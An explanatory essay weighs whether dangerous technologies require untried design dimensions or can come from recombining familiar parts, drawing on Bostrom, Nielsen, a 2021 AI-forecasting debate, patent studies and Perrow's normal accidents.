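# Does dangerous technology require untried dimensions of design, or can it come from recombining known parts?

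## The question and the terms it needs

People often have to judge the safety of a new technology before anyone has built it. The easiest evidence to get is the record of similar things that did no harm, but people disagree about how much that record shows about the new technology. On one view, a new arrangement of familiar things will not cause a catastrophe, because people have already tried so many similar ones; a real hazard would require a kind of change that nobody has explored. Someone made this argument in a 2021 comment on an online debate about the pace of AI progress, but the question also comes up for weapons, particle accelerators and engineered organisms.

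We know without testing it that heating a bowl of sand in a microwave oven won't destroy a city. A fission bomb, which releases energy by splitting heavy atomic nuclei, is also an arrangement of matter, and two of them destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. What difference between the sand and the bomb explains why only the bomb can do this?

A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce, but people know this only because physicists worked it out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this point in *How civilization could destroy itself*, an April 2019 stage conversation with Chris Anderson, the head of the conference organisation TED. He asks the audience to suppose that baking sand in a microwave had turned out to set off a nuclear explosion. He grants that this is physically impossible, but asks how anyone could have known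 that before doing the relevant physics. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) develops the idea at more length as "easy nukes", an imaginary world in which somebody can make a nuclear bomb by arranging a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right way. The parts are all household objects, so the danger comes entirely from how they are arranged.

The difference between the sand and the bomb might be the bomb's exotic ingredient. Or it might be a lucky fact about physics, in which case the familiarity of sand and ovens did not make them safe.

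### Design spaces, and three ways to be new

A *design space* is the set of all ways a thing could be built or an experiment run. A *configuration* is one point in that space, with every choice fixed. A *dimension* is something that can vary between configurations, such as temperature, purity, scale or type of part. The vocabulary comes from engineering. Shaw and Petre (2024), in *Design Spaces and How Software Designers Use Them*, describe a simple version in which each dimension is a decision, its values are the available choices, and each point is a complete design.

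Cleaning a bathroom has a small design space. Its dimensions include the amount of each cleaning product, the water temperature and whether the window is open. Suppose a household has used two products for years without trouble, always separately. One day somebody pours the usual dose of each into the same bucket, and the mixture gives off a toxic gas. This is a *recombination*, a new arrangement of parts that people have already tried individually, with each part kept within the range they tried.

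The gas is the result of an *interaction*, an effect of parts together that nobody can predict by adding their separate effects. If g(A, B) is the amount of gas from dose A of one product and dose B of the other, the size of the interaction is

g(A, B) − g(A, 0) − g(0, B) + g(0, 0).

The last three terms are all zero here, so all of the gas comes from the interaction. The household could not have discovered the interaction by testing either product alone, however many more tests it ran.

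The amount of harm may depend on a *threshold*, a value at which a small further change produces a large change in outcome. The gas may stay too thin to notice with the window open, but in a closed room, slightly more of either product could raise the concentration past the level that injures the lungs.

Drug manufacturers face the bathroom problem on an industrial scale. *Q8, Q9, and Q10 Questions and Answers (R5)* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers manufacturers that vary one process setting at a time and find an acceptable range for each. The FDA lets them use those ranges, but does not accept that the ranges together amount to a design space, because one-at-a-time experiments may miss interactions. (Regulators use "design space" more narrowly than engineers do, for the region in which a manufacturer has shown that quality is assured.) The FDA does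 not ask for a test of every combination either. Manufacturers choose which settings to vary together based on a risk assessment, and have to justify the choice.

Combinations multiply too fast for designers to try more than a small fraction of them. Shaw and Petre cite Lane's description of software user interfaces, whose functional part has 25 dimensions with three to five alternatives on each. Even with only three alternatives per dimension, there are 3 to the power of 25 configurations, or about 847 billion. Designers could have used every alternative many times and still have tried almost none of the configurations. A design made of familiar parts may therefore be untried, and an argument that assumes otherwise has skipped the hard step.

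A new technology can recombine known parts, vary an untried dimension, or extend the range of a known one. An *untried dimension* is a respect in which nothing tried so far has varied. A *range extension* pushes a known dimension beyond the values tried so far. For example, a taller bridge may have the same steel and form as its predecessors, but nobody has built one at that height. Range extensions are very common, yet people tend to leave them out when they pose the question. They matter because a long series of harmless steps along a dimension does not rule out a threshold just past the last step.

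| Example | What changes | Classification | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cleaners in one bucket | Two familiar products, at their usual doses, come together | Recombination | No |
| A taller bridge | Height goes beyond the tallest bridge so far | Range extension | No, if material and form stay the same |
| Purified uranium | The share of the readily fissile isotope rises far above its natural level | Range extension or untried dimension | Yes |
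| A cell built from mirror-image molecules | The handedness of the cell's molecules is reversed throughout | Untried dimension, or recombination of known chemistry | Yes |
| A larger language model | The network and its training data grow | Range extension in size | Yes, as to what the growth can produce |

The uranium entry is disputed because the answer depends on what the dimension is called. Purity is a very old dimension, since metalworkers have refined ores for thousands of years, but nobody knew before the twentieth century that the proportion of one isotope to another could vary. Mirror-image cells raise a similar difficulty. Many biological molecules could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, as gloves do, but known life builds its proteins from one hand only. Nobody has made a whole organism of the opposite hand, though chemists can already make some of the molecules that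 would go into one.

Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce it. A *capability jump* is a gain in what AI systems can do that is much larger than the earlier trend implies. People can agree that a bigger language model extends a known range of sizes and still disagree about whether greater size alone could produce a capability jump or whether that would take some new ingredient.

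Shaw and Petre help explain why such disputes are hard to settle. To define a design space, a designer selects some of a thing's properties as dimensions, and the selection depends on the purpose and changes as understanding improves. Someone who lists the dimensions after an accident can therefore cheat, perhaps unintentionally, by including one along which the accident was new. If two products were mixed in a bucket, for example, the list could include the number of products, which had always been one before. If that is allowed, the claim that danger requires an untried dimension fits every disaster and can't help predict any, so it has content only if somebody fixes the list beforehand.

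### Two claims about past safety

The view that danger requires an untried dimension draws on two separate claims, which people often run together:

- (a) Inside explored territory, past safety is strong evidence that the next configuration is safe.
- (b) Outside explored territory, past safety is weak evidence.

Claim (a) supports the *coverage argument*, which infers that a new configuration is harmless because many similar ones have been tried and were harmless. If this inference is strong enough, anything truly dangerous must lie outside the range of what has been tried, and the view follows. Claim (b) is that evidence of safety is weak outside that range. Weak evidence of safety is not evidence of danger, and most untried dimensions may well be harmless.

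A person can hold (b) and reject (a). The household with the bucket has good reason to, because it stayed within the tried range on every dimension and still made poison. Someone who takes that case seriously will distrust the past record outside explored territory, and inside it too unless people have tested the parts together.

One can also hold (a) and reject (b). People who treat all past inventions as a *reference class*, a set of past cases used to estimate a probability for a new case, take this position. They argue that no invention has so far destroyed the civilisation that made it, so the next one probably won't either, however strange it is. Bostrom more or less accepts the premise but resists the conclusion. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey, and none has been black, his term for a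 technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He explains this by saying that "we have just been lucky", and a lucky run of draws is little evidence of what is left in the urn.

Drug regulation is a fair example of acting on both claims. The EMA, the European Union's medicines agency, does not count work inside an approved design space as a change, but moving outside it is a change and normally starts a new approval process. To get a design space approved, the manufacturer must first show how materials and settings act in combination, so the regulators' version of (a) is considerably more demanding than "nothing has gone wrong so far". Good batches made at one setting are mostly evidence about that setting, and the FDA warns that production data alone may not support a wider region of operation where a factory has run fixed equipment within narrow ranges.

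Range extensions don't fit neatly under either claim. A bridge two per cent taller than the current record is technically outside the range that has been tried, but few engineers would say that the record of existing bridges had become irrelevant to it. As a design moves beyond the tried values, past safety gradually becomes weaker evidence if outcomes change smoothly, but it can lose its force all at once if there is a threshold nearby. The record alone does not show which is the case.

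### Accident, search and the size of the harm

The strength of the record also depends on whether the danger would come about by chance or through deliberate effort. In the TED conversation, Anderson objects to the microwave story by arguing that if large nuclear reactions were easy to start, the Earth would never have been stable enough for life to evolve. He is appealing to the *natural record*, which is what nature has already tried without catastrophe, used as evidence about an experiment. Bostrom replies that some things are easy to do on purpose but don't happen by chance, such as stacking ten blocks, which anyone can do but nobody finds in nature.

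The reply is a good one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one configuration in a billion is dangerous. A thousand random trials then have about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a dangerous one, so we should expect them all to be harmless even though dangerous configurations exist. Someone who understands what to look for may still find one directly. A clean record is therefore much better evidence against stumbling into a disaster than against finding one by deliberate search. The bucket of cleaners is an example of an accident, while physicists reached the fission bomb through a deliberate search by a great many people. Even a search for cheap energy or a better drug, with no harm intended, can come across dangerous configurations.

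Bostrom's classification of technological vulnerabilities separates accidents from deliberate destruction. Type-0 covers accidents, in which a technology carries a hidden risk and devastates civilisation without anyone intending it. He thinks this risk is usually negligible but could be significant, especially where a technology disturbs nature in a novel way or introduces "historically unprecedented conditions". That is close to saying that accidents on this scale require an untried dimension or a large range extension. Type-1 covers deliberate destruction that has become too easy, and his main example is a recombination of glass, metal and a battery.

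Harm also differs greatly in scale. The mixed cleaners injure whoever is in the room. Bostrom uses "civilisational devastation" to mean an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in the world's economic output that lasts over a decade. By that measure the destruction of Hiroshima was a local harm, terrible as it was. Anyone who says that recombination "cannot be dangerous" needs to say which scale of harm they mean, because mixing the cleaners already causes local harm.

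The size of the harm also changes how much evidence is enough. If people have run a procedure a thousand times under the same conditions without an accident, the usual statistical upper bound on the chance of an accident next time (at 95 per cent confidence) is about 3 in 1,000. That could be acceptable for a cleaning product with mild side effects. But if an accident would kill 15 per cent of the world's population, more than a billion people, the same bound allows an expected toll of over three million deaths per trial.

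A recombination with only local effects can also do civilisational harm if it is easy enough to repeat. Bostrom calls a technology a Type-1 vulnerability if it makes moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. One person with a home-made nuclear bomb could not bring down civilisation, but if almost anyone could make one, he thinks it plausible that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small bomb, he thinks most cities might escape. But if the same five people could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he expects that civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

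Three positions follow. The first is that a serious danger requires an untried dimension. The second is that known parts are enough, because they can interact, cross thresholds or be deliberately searched for dangerous combinations. The third is that only someone who understands the mechanism can tell whether an untried dimension is needed. The positions differ mainly on claim (a), and on whether anyone can say where explored territory ends without already understanding how the technology works.

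## The case that danger needs an untried dimension

Bostrom uses sand in a microwave oven to show how little people can know about an experiment before they understand the physics. In December 2021, a reader used the same example to reach nearly the opposite conclusion in a comment on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* (2021). This is the transcript of an online discussion between Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo, Eliezer Yudkowsky and six other people who study or fund work on the risks of AI. They were arguing about whether AI would improve gradually or in a sudden leap. During the discussion, Rob Bensinger asked what somebody in 1800 could have worked out about a future city-destroying bomb, and answered that it was not much.

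The commenter thinks that by 1800, or at least by 1810, such a person could have predicted that nuclear bombs would not destroy the planet, and that large organisations rather than mad scientists would build them.

The commenter bases the first prediction on the natural record. Meteors have hit the Earth and volcanoes have erupted without starting a chain reaction, which suggests that the bomb won't start one. The Earth also already holds materials in all sorts of concentrations, and none of them has blown it up by chance, which suggests that gathering a lot of some material in a bomb won't either. The commenter admits that this reasoning isn't airtight but calls it "really strong".

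The second prediction depends on a more general argument, and this is where the sand comes in. In steps, it goes like this:

1. People and natural processes have already tried a vast number of arrangements of matter.
2. Physical law is regular, so a mechanism that could destroy a city in one arrangement would have weaker effects in arrangements that are only somewhat similar.
3. Nobody has seen such effects in the arrangements around us.
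4. A new arrangement that varies only explored dimensions is therefore very likely safe.
5. Anything that does destroy a city therefore very likely needs a change along a dimension nobody has tried, for example an expensive material.

Glassmakers have melted sand in furnaces for thousands of years, lightning fuses beach sand into glass tubes, and people have put all sorts of things in microwave ovens. Together, these cases vary the material, the temperature and the way energy is delivered, though none is exactly the same as microwaving a bowl of sand. If microwaved sand could destroy a city, we would expect to see something unusual in glass furnaces now and then, or an occasional enormous explosion when lightning strikes a beach.

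The argument depends mostly on the premise about weaker effects. As the software example showed, safe trials by themselves cover very little of a design space. But if each safe trial is also evidence about many similar arrangements, trying a small fraction of the space may be enough.

### Would there be weaker traces?

There would often be warning signs before a technology became dangerous. A little more gunpowder makes a slightly bigger explosion, and people had watched charcoal burn long before anyone mixed it into gunpowder. Someone who had never seen an explosive could still have learned from fire that some materials release a lot of heat once ignited.

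Chain reactions are a harder case. *Don't fear the strangelet*, an essay on hypothetical physics disasters (a strangelet is a conjectured lump of exotic matter), gives two conditions for a runaway reaction. Each reaction must release energy, and it must produce more of whatever triggers the next reaction than it uses up. Suppose that each reaction triggers *k* further reactions on average. If *k* is below 1, a single starting reaction leads to a total of

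1 + *k* + *k*² + ... = 1/(1 − *k*)

reactions before the chain dies out. That is 2 reactions when *k* is 0.5 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. A hundred reactions among the atoms in a spoonful of material are far too few for anyone to notice without sensitive instruments. But if *k* is 1.01, the chain grows for as long as the fuel lasts, and the 5,000th generation alone contains about 4 × 10²¹ reactions. So there is a weaker trace just below the threshold, as the argument requires, but it may be so weak that nobody sees it. One critic in the comment thread asks how much people in 1800 should have raised their estimate of the danger if aliens had told them, correctly, that the bomb would use an extremely fast chain reaction. The commenter's reply doesn't take this up.

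Other mechanisms may show no sign of danger until every part is in place. A four-digit lock stays shut when only three of the digits are right. If a dangerous arrangement works the same way, any number of near misses will look harmless.

People also have to recognise a trace when they see one. Another reader in the thread recalls that before anyone knew about nuclear energy, physicists suspected that the Sun got its heat from gravitational collapse, and calculated its maximum age on that basis. Geologists calculated a minimum age from the Earth's history that was longer than the physicists' maximum, and the geologists were right. The Sun was a conspicuous trace of nuclear energy, but for most of history nobody could tell what it was a trace of. The claim that nobody has seen any traces may only mean that nobody has recognised any.

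The premise does have a decent defence. A mechanism that a kitchen appliance could trigger would probably have left crude traces, such as a history of unexplained kitchen explosions, as well as subtle ones. Nuclear energy stayed hidden partly because it is so hard to release in large amounts. The premise is therefore most believable for hazards that are easy to set off by accident, which are the ones the sand example is meant to rule out. It is less believable for an arrangement that somebody has to get exactly right, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes".

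### From safe trials to the source of disasters

Even if a new arrangement along explored dimensions is very likely safe, it doesn't follow that a disaster, if one comes, will probably come from an untried dimension. That also depends on how often people try each kind of design.

Suppose people try a million new recombinations, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and ten changes along untried dimensions, each with a 1 per cent chance. Each change along an untried dimension is 10,000 times as dangerous as each recombination. But the expected number of disasters is 1 from the recombinations and 0.1 from the untried dimensions, so a disaster would be ten times as likely to come from a recombination. A clean record wouldn't rule out a one-in-a-million risk per recombination, because a million past trials would still have a 37 per cent chance of all being harmless.

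These numbers are invented, and with others the untried dimensions would dominate. The example matters because "danger needs an untried dimension" can mean two things. One is that any given recombination is very unlikely to be dangerous, which is close to what the commenter wrote. The other is that people looking for the next catastrophe should look only at untried dimensions, which the argument doesn't establish.

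### Would large organisations get there first?

The prediction about large organisations follows from the last step of the argument. If familiar arrangements are safe, anyone who wants to destroy a city has to depart from them, which takes effort. Rare materials and extreme conditions cost money, so a government will probably reach them before a lone inventor does. The first nuclear bombs fit this prediction well, since they came from the Manhattan Project, an enormous wartime US government programme.

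But the inference also assumes that dimensions stay untried because they are expensive. Some stay untried because nobody has thought of them, or because everyone believes they lead nowhere. An example from the thread is Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a method invented in 1976 that lets two strangers agree on a secret key over a line that others can overhear. Before then, it wasn't clear that this was possible. Ralph Merkle had already found a clumsier method independently, and the British intelligence agency GCHQ had made the same kind of discovery in secret. According to one reader, Whitfield Diffie had been certain that it couldn't be done, but kept working on it because he had heard that somebody called Merkle was convinced it could. The discoverers included a large organisation, but also individuals who needed no rare material. Key exchange is benign, but the five steps don't explain why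 a dangerous idea couldn't be just as cheap.

Christiano gives better support for the prediction in the discussion itself. He says that making something valuable generally takes a lot of work, and that more people work on a problem when the rewards are larger. If so, someone will usually have already made the easy discoveries in a big field. Yudkowsky agrees that things often take a lot of work, but he doesn't think this settles the matter, because sometimes 20 or 200 people are enough and there aren't always weaker predecessors. Bensinger objects that physics determined the size of the bomb project. He says that if the physics had been different, somebody might have built the bomb as quietly as the mathematician Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem, in secret for seven years.

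Christiano's point seems right for things that many people are trying to find. It is much less reassuring about hazards in neglected fields, or hazards that nobody is looking for because nobody wants them. So the prediction about large organisations is reasonable when a hazard depends on expensive materials, but it doesn't follow from the coverage argument alone. The prediction is also only about who develops something first. Once a government has shown that something works, everyone else knows it's possible, and even a rumour of such a success helped Diffie.

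### How much a million safe trials are worth

The coverage argument depends on past trials being comparable to the new case, and some arithmetic shows how much. Suppose that people have run a million comparable trials without a disaster. If each trial had a chance *p* of disaster, the chance of getting through *n* trials unharmed would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

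(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With a million trials the bound is about 3 in a million.

Now suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the new case isn't comparable after all, because it differs from the old ones in some way that matters. Suppose also that in this event the risk of disaster is 10 per cent. The overall risk is then at most about

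0.99 × 0.000003 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001,

or 1 in 1,000. That is more than 300 times the bound, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent doubt. More trials of the same kind would hardly help. A billion safe trials would lower the bound to 3 in a billion, and the overall figure would still be about 1 in 1,000.

| Chance that the new case is not comparable | Overall risk, per million | Multiple of the rule-of-three bound |
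|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 103 | 34 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,003 | 334 |
| 1 in 10 | 10,003 | 3,334 |

(A million safe trials, and a 10 per cent risk if the new case is not comparable.)

The argument is therefore only as strong as the claim that the new case is like the old ones. We would have to be about 99.997 per cent sure of that claim to keep our doubt about it from adding more risk than the bound itself. Most of us probably are that sure about the bowl of sand. But much of this confidence comes from knowing some physics and chemistry, and someone who had only the list of safe trials would have less reason for it.

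A defender of the argument can fairly object that 10 per cent is too high, since most untried things are harmless. If the risk in the non-comparable case were 0.1 per cent, the overall figure would fall to about 13 in a million, roughly four times the bound. But nobody has a good way to estimate that risk for a case that differs from everything in the record.

A million trials may also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose they consist of 100 different arrangements, each repeated 10,000 times, and the danger depends only on the arrangement. They then count as only 100 trials, and the rule of three gives a bound of about 3 in 100, which is 10,000 times weaker than the 3 in a million for independent trials. Similarly, glassmakers have fired sand an immense number of times over thousands of years, but in far fewer different ways.

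### The replies in the thread

The critic who asked about the aliens doesn't think the argument is strong even for nuclear bombs. The commenter had compared it with the argument that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, is safe because cosmic rays (fast particles from space) hit the Earth all the time and do no harm. The critic replies that physicists also understand in great detail how the collider works. An observer in 1800 didn't understand the bomb in this way, and knew of neither cosmic rays nor natural nuclear reactors (uranium deposits in which fission once ran by itself). For all anyone knew then, any nuclear weapon might set off a chain reaction in its surroundings.

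This is a good objection, but it doesn't answer the whole argument. People in 1800 knew about volcanoes and could see that violent heat doesn't set fire to the whole world. But they couldn't tell whether a volcano is like a nuclear bomb in the respects that matter. A volcano is as violent as the bomb, but it doesn't gather purified uranium or plutonium in one place.

The commenter's two predictions are also in tension. If a city-destroying bomb needs an untried dimension, the record of familiar arrangements is weak evidence about what the bomb will do, including whether it will stop at one city. The prediction that the planet would survive therefore depends on something very similar having already happened in nature. Natural reactors might be evidence of that, but nobody in 1800 could have cited them.

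The critic also objects that survivors only look back on histories in which the world didn't end, so they tend to conclude that unprecedented events are harmless. This objection applies to disasters that leave no observers, but it is much weaker against the sand example, because if heated sand had ever destroyed a city, people in other cities would have heard about it.

The commenter answers that people in 1800 had plenty of information but couldn't interpret it. A superintelligent observer, they say, could have worked out modern quantum physics from light, the rules of alchemy and the colours that metals give to a flame. They concede that an average natural philosopher of the time would have known nothing about nuclear weapons. Their own argument uses observations that such a person might have made, but combines them with "a much more modern view of the character of physical law". They find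 it interesting that people today are better at reasoning about unfamiliar phenomena, and not only because people now know more physics.

That may be true, but it's awkward for the coverage argument. That argument was that a city-destroying mechanism would leave traces, so if nobody has seen any we can relax. But the traces of nuclear physics were everywhere in 1800 and nobody could interpret them, and an observer who can't interpret traces learns little from seeing none. The commenter could say that we are much better at interpreting them today, and for ordinary matter at ordinary temperatures this is surely right. In that case, the reassurance comes from our understanding of physics at least as much as from the number of things people have tried.

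The critic doesn't see why superintelligent observers matter, since the example was about ordinary scientists who don't know the relevant laws. In the original discussion, those scientists stood for people today trying to forecast AI. The commenter says this comparison could mean either that today's forecasters are neglecting good ways of reasoning about intelligence that they already have, or that they lack methods that only later generations will discover. The commenter thinks the first is closer to the truth. The critic ends by remarking that the two of them had completely different ideas of what the point was.

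The commenter cautioned in the original comment that these arguments may work less well for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, than for nuclear bombs. The commenter doesn't give a reason, but the critic's remarks suggest one. Humans are the only known example of general intelligence, and the process that produced them was completely different from AI development. Other primates have a fraction of our brain size and seem to have a much smaller fraction of our ability to handle complex concepts. The critic says that nobody knows why, or whether this matters for AI.

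## The case that known parts are enough

The coverage argument works only if each safe trial is evidence about many similar arrangements that nobody has tried. People who think known parts are enough to make dangerous technology have several reasons to doubt this. The simplest is that there are so many possible arrangements.

### More combinations than anyone can try

Suppose that a workshop stocks 1,000 parts, all of which people have used for years without harm. The number of different sets of *k* parts is

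1000! / (*k*! × (1000 − *k*)!).

| Parts in each set | Number of different sets | Time to try them all, at a million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 6 months |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 166 years |
| 4 | 41,417,124,750 | about 41,400 years |

The table counts only which parts go together. People can also combine the same four parts in different amounts, orders and positions, so there are far more configurations than the table counts. Testing every pair also doesn't show what larger sets will do. A fire needs fuel, oxygen and a source of heat, so someone who tested only pairs might conclude that fire was impossible.

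The economist W. Brian Arthur, in *Where Darwin doesn't fit* (2009), argues that technology develops by recombination. For example, GPS measures how long signals take to travel between a location and at least four satellites. Its designers combined satellites, computer chips, radio transmitters, receivers and atomic clocks, all of which already existed.

Patents give some idea of how common it is to invent by recombining known parts. In *Invention as a combinatorial process* (2015), Youn, Strumsky and colleagues studied US patents from 1790 to 2010. The patent office labels what is new about an invention with one or more codes, from a list of about 161,000. They found that 77 per cent of patents had at least two codes, and about 60 per cent of new patents used a combination that no earlier patent had used. The 60 per cent figure has hardly changed in almost 200 years, although the office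 has added new codes much more slowly since about 1870.

These codes are a rough guide to what counts as a known part. One code covers measuring devices that use superconductors above 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero), whether they work at 35 kelvin or 90. A patent that extends a range, such as operating temperature, can therefore look like a pure recombination. Youn and colleagues also had no measure of an invention's importance or danger.

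*Innovation through Recombination* (Teng, 2025) uses a stricter definition. It breaks drugs down into functional groups, the standard chemical units that govern a molecule's properties. Of the new anti-allergy drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79 per cent recombined groups that earlier drugs had used, and only 13 per cent introduced a new group. But among drugs that entered clinical trials, those with a new group caused a larger stock market reaction and got more citations from later patents. In this industry, then, recombination was much more common, but new groups tended to have more commercial value, which doesn't show that they were more dangerous.

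Arthur's claim is also so broad that both sides can accept it. Radar relied on a phenomenon that people hadn't harnessed before, the reflection of radio waves by metal objects. Arthur still counts it as a combination because the transmitters, circuits and receivers already existed. By that standard, every technology is a combination, including the fission bomb. Someone who thinks danger needs an untried dimension can agree, and reply that the newly harnessed phenomenon was the untried dimension. A counterexample to that view needs both familiar parts and familiar phenomena. The mixed cleaning products are one, but they harm only the people in the room.

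### Are most combinations dull?

An obvious objection to these large numbers is that nearly all of the combinations do nothing interesting. In *Recombinant Growth*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1998) models new ideas as combinations of old ones, like the hybrids plant breeders get by crossing existing varieties. He concludes that growth is ultimately limited less by the supply of ideas than by our ability to turn them into something usable.

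*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of this kind, works through an example that starts with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs. Most of the pairs are useless, like chicken ice cream, but if 1 per cent are viable, they add 49 ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 6,076 untried pairs, which add about 61 more ideas. The process repeats, and by the sixth period there are 153 million new pairs. If each one cost $1 million to test, the US economy of 2020 could pay for only 21 million tests a year. So people keep running more trials, but the number of things they could try grows faster.

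We are fairly safe from accidents if most combinations are dull. But if only one in ten million of the workshop's 41 billion sets of four were dangerous, there would be about 4,100 dangerous sets.

It also matters how harmful the worst combinations are. Jones (2023), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, studies ideas whose productivity follows a thin-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, where extreme values are very rare. The same mathematics can describe harm. If harm followed a bell curve, the worst of the 499,500 pairs would typically be about 4.6 standard deviations above the average, and the worst of the 41 billion sets of four about 6.6. With 83,000 times as many combinations, the worst would be only about 40 per cent further from the average.

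The result is very different if the distribution is heavy-tailed. If the chance of a harm greater than *x* is 1/*x*, so that a harm ten times as large is one-tenth as likely, the worst of the sets of four would typically be about 83,000 times as bad as the worst of the pairs. Nobody knows which kind of distribution describes untried technologies. But fires and epidemics spread faster as they grow. Most stay small and a few become enormous, so a bell curve would be a poor guess for hazards like these.

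### Searching on purpose

The rarity of dangerous combinations protects much less against someone who knows what to look for than against someone searching at random. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, explains this with ice-nine, a fictional form of ice from a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes any water it touches. Nielsen sees some merit in the argument that ice-nine must be impossible because it would otherwise have formed long ago, but he also finds a serious flaw. Water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that only an infinitesimal fraction of the arrangements have occurred on Earth in billions of years. An adversary who understood water deeply would concentrate on the arrangements likely to cause trouble.

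Nielsen doesn't think ice-nine is likely to exist. He argues that new weapons usually come from a search guided by better understanding. Water is perhaps not the best example, because its molecules don't arrange themselves at random either. They tend to settle into low-energy arrangements, so a stable form of ice that was easy to reach would probably have formed already. The argument is stronger for things that matter has no tendency to form on its own, such as machines.

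A combination lock shows how much guidance can shorten a search. A lock with 20 wheels of ten digits each has 10²⁰ combinations. Someone who can feel each wheel settle into place needs at most 200 tries, because they can solve one wheel at a time. But this only works if partly correct attempts give detectable signs of progress, and the coverage argument depends on the same condition. Without those signs, someone working by trial and error has no guidance and needs a theory from which they can work out the answer in advance.

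Arthur and his colleague Wolfgang Polak saw something similar in a computer experiment. Their program started with one simple logic circuit and wired copies of it together at random. Whenever a circuit performed one of the useful functions on a list, it became a building block for later circuits. Most combinations were useless, but after about a quarter of a million steps, the program had produced an eight-bit adder, the basis of a simple calculator.

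An adder of this kind has 16 inputs and 9 outputs, so there are 2 to the power of 589,824 possible tables linking inputs to outputs. That number has more than 177,000 digits, and picking tables at random would never have found the right one. The program succeeded because it built complex circuits from simpler ones it had already found. When Arthur and Polak took the simpler functions off the list, the complex circuits no longer appeared.

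This is somewhat reassuring, since a complicated and dangerous technology will probably have simpler ancestors. But the ancestors may not look like warnings. Radio, for example, was a stepping stone to radar but not a weak form of it.

Theory can also take people well beyond what experience suggests. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well. Leahy said of the atomic bomb: "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." He was relying on his extensive experience with chemical explosives, which turned out to be the wrong comparison for a nuclear weapon.

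Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, extends the argument to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that can outperform people at virtually any intellectual task. He calls a cheap, easy technology that could end humanity or kill most people a "recipe for ruin". He says nobody knows of one yet, but that ASI might quickly find recipes that would otherwise have taken centuries to discover or never been found.

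To find a dangerous combination of known ideas, an AI system would have to understand where to look, just as a human adversary would. Speed alone wouldn't be enough, because just 266 ideas can form about 10⁸⁰ combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Understanding where to look could also help people find defences. Nielsen considers the objection that society would deal with smaller problems as they came up. He agrees that this has usually worked, but doubts that institutions could adapt fast enough if capabilities improved very suddenly.

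### A planet that has never seen fire

Some arrangements may be dangerous even though they have been stable for a very long time. Nielsen imagines a planet covered in grains of magnesium instead of sand. Each grain has a thin coating of inert magnesium oxide, formed when the air contained a little oxygen. The air is now carbon dioxide, which is good at putting out fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one.

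Then somebody makes a little oxygen and an intense spark, and some of the grains catch fire through their coating. Magnesium burns so hot that it breaks up the carbon dioxide around it, which supplies more oxygen. The fire spreads from grain to grain and consumes everything it reaches. The inhabitants would have found this absurd before they knew the chemistry, but once they knew it, anyone could start the fire.

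Whether this is a recombination depends on the planet's history. The old atmosphere had some oxygen, and if the planet has lightning, it has had sparks too. Combining a similar amount of oxygen with a spark would then be a recombination. Using a flask of pure oxygen would be a range extension, since the old air held only a little. A spark hotter than anything that had ever been on the planet would be a range extension in temperature.

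The spark isn't an untried dimension, because temperature already varies on the planet. But inhabitants who had never heard of oxygen couldn't have listed it as a dimension, so adding it would be a kind of change that none of them had considered, even though a visiting chemist would see only more of something the planet already had.

Lightning is also a problem for the example. If burning magnesium can get its oxygen from carbon dioxide, a lightning strike or a meteorite might have started the fire long ago. The example works only if no natural event was hot enough to ignite the grains without extra oxygen. A long history of violent lightning would therefore be quite good evidence that the planet was safe from sparks alone, as the coverage argument says. Nielsen admits he has made only basic checks of the chemistry. Even so, the example describes a plausible way that ordinary chemistry could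 make a world unstable without anyone suspecting it.

It also shows that the surroundings belong in the design space, because a configuration with a good safety record in one environment may be dangerous in another. On Earth, people combine oxygen and a spark every time they light a stove. Nielsen makes a similar point about disease, noting that whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems can fight it.

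### Accidents without a broken part

Complex systems can also fail in ways that nobody would find by checking their parts. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this idea in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and closed valves blocked the backup supply. A relief valve opened correctly but then stuck, letting cooling water escape from the reactor. An indicator light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it had closed. They also thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

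Perrow argues that ordinary problems, such as stuck valves and misleading lights, become dangerous together in systems with two properties. One is complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways operators can't easily predict or observe. The other is tight coupling, where one event leads quickly to the next and leaves little time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people usually have time to correct a mistake. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thinks some accidents there are unavoidable, though he doesn't claim they are frequent.

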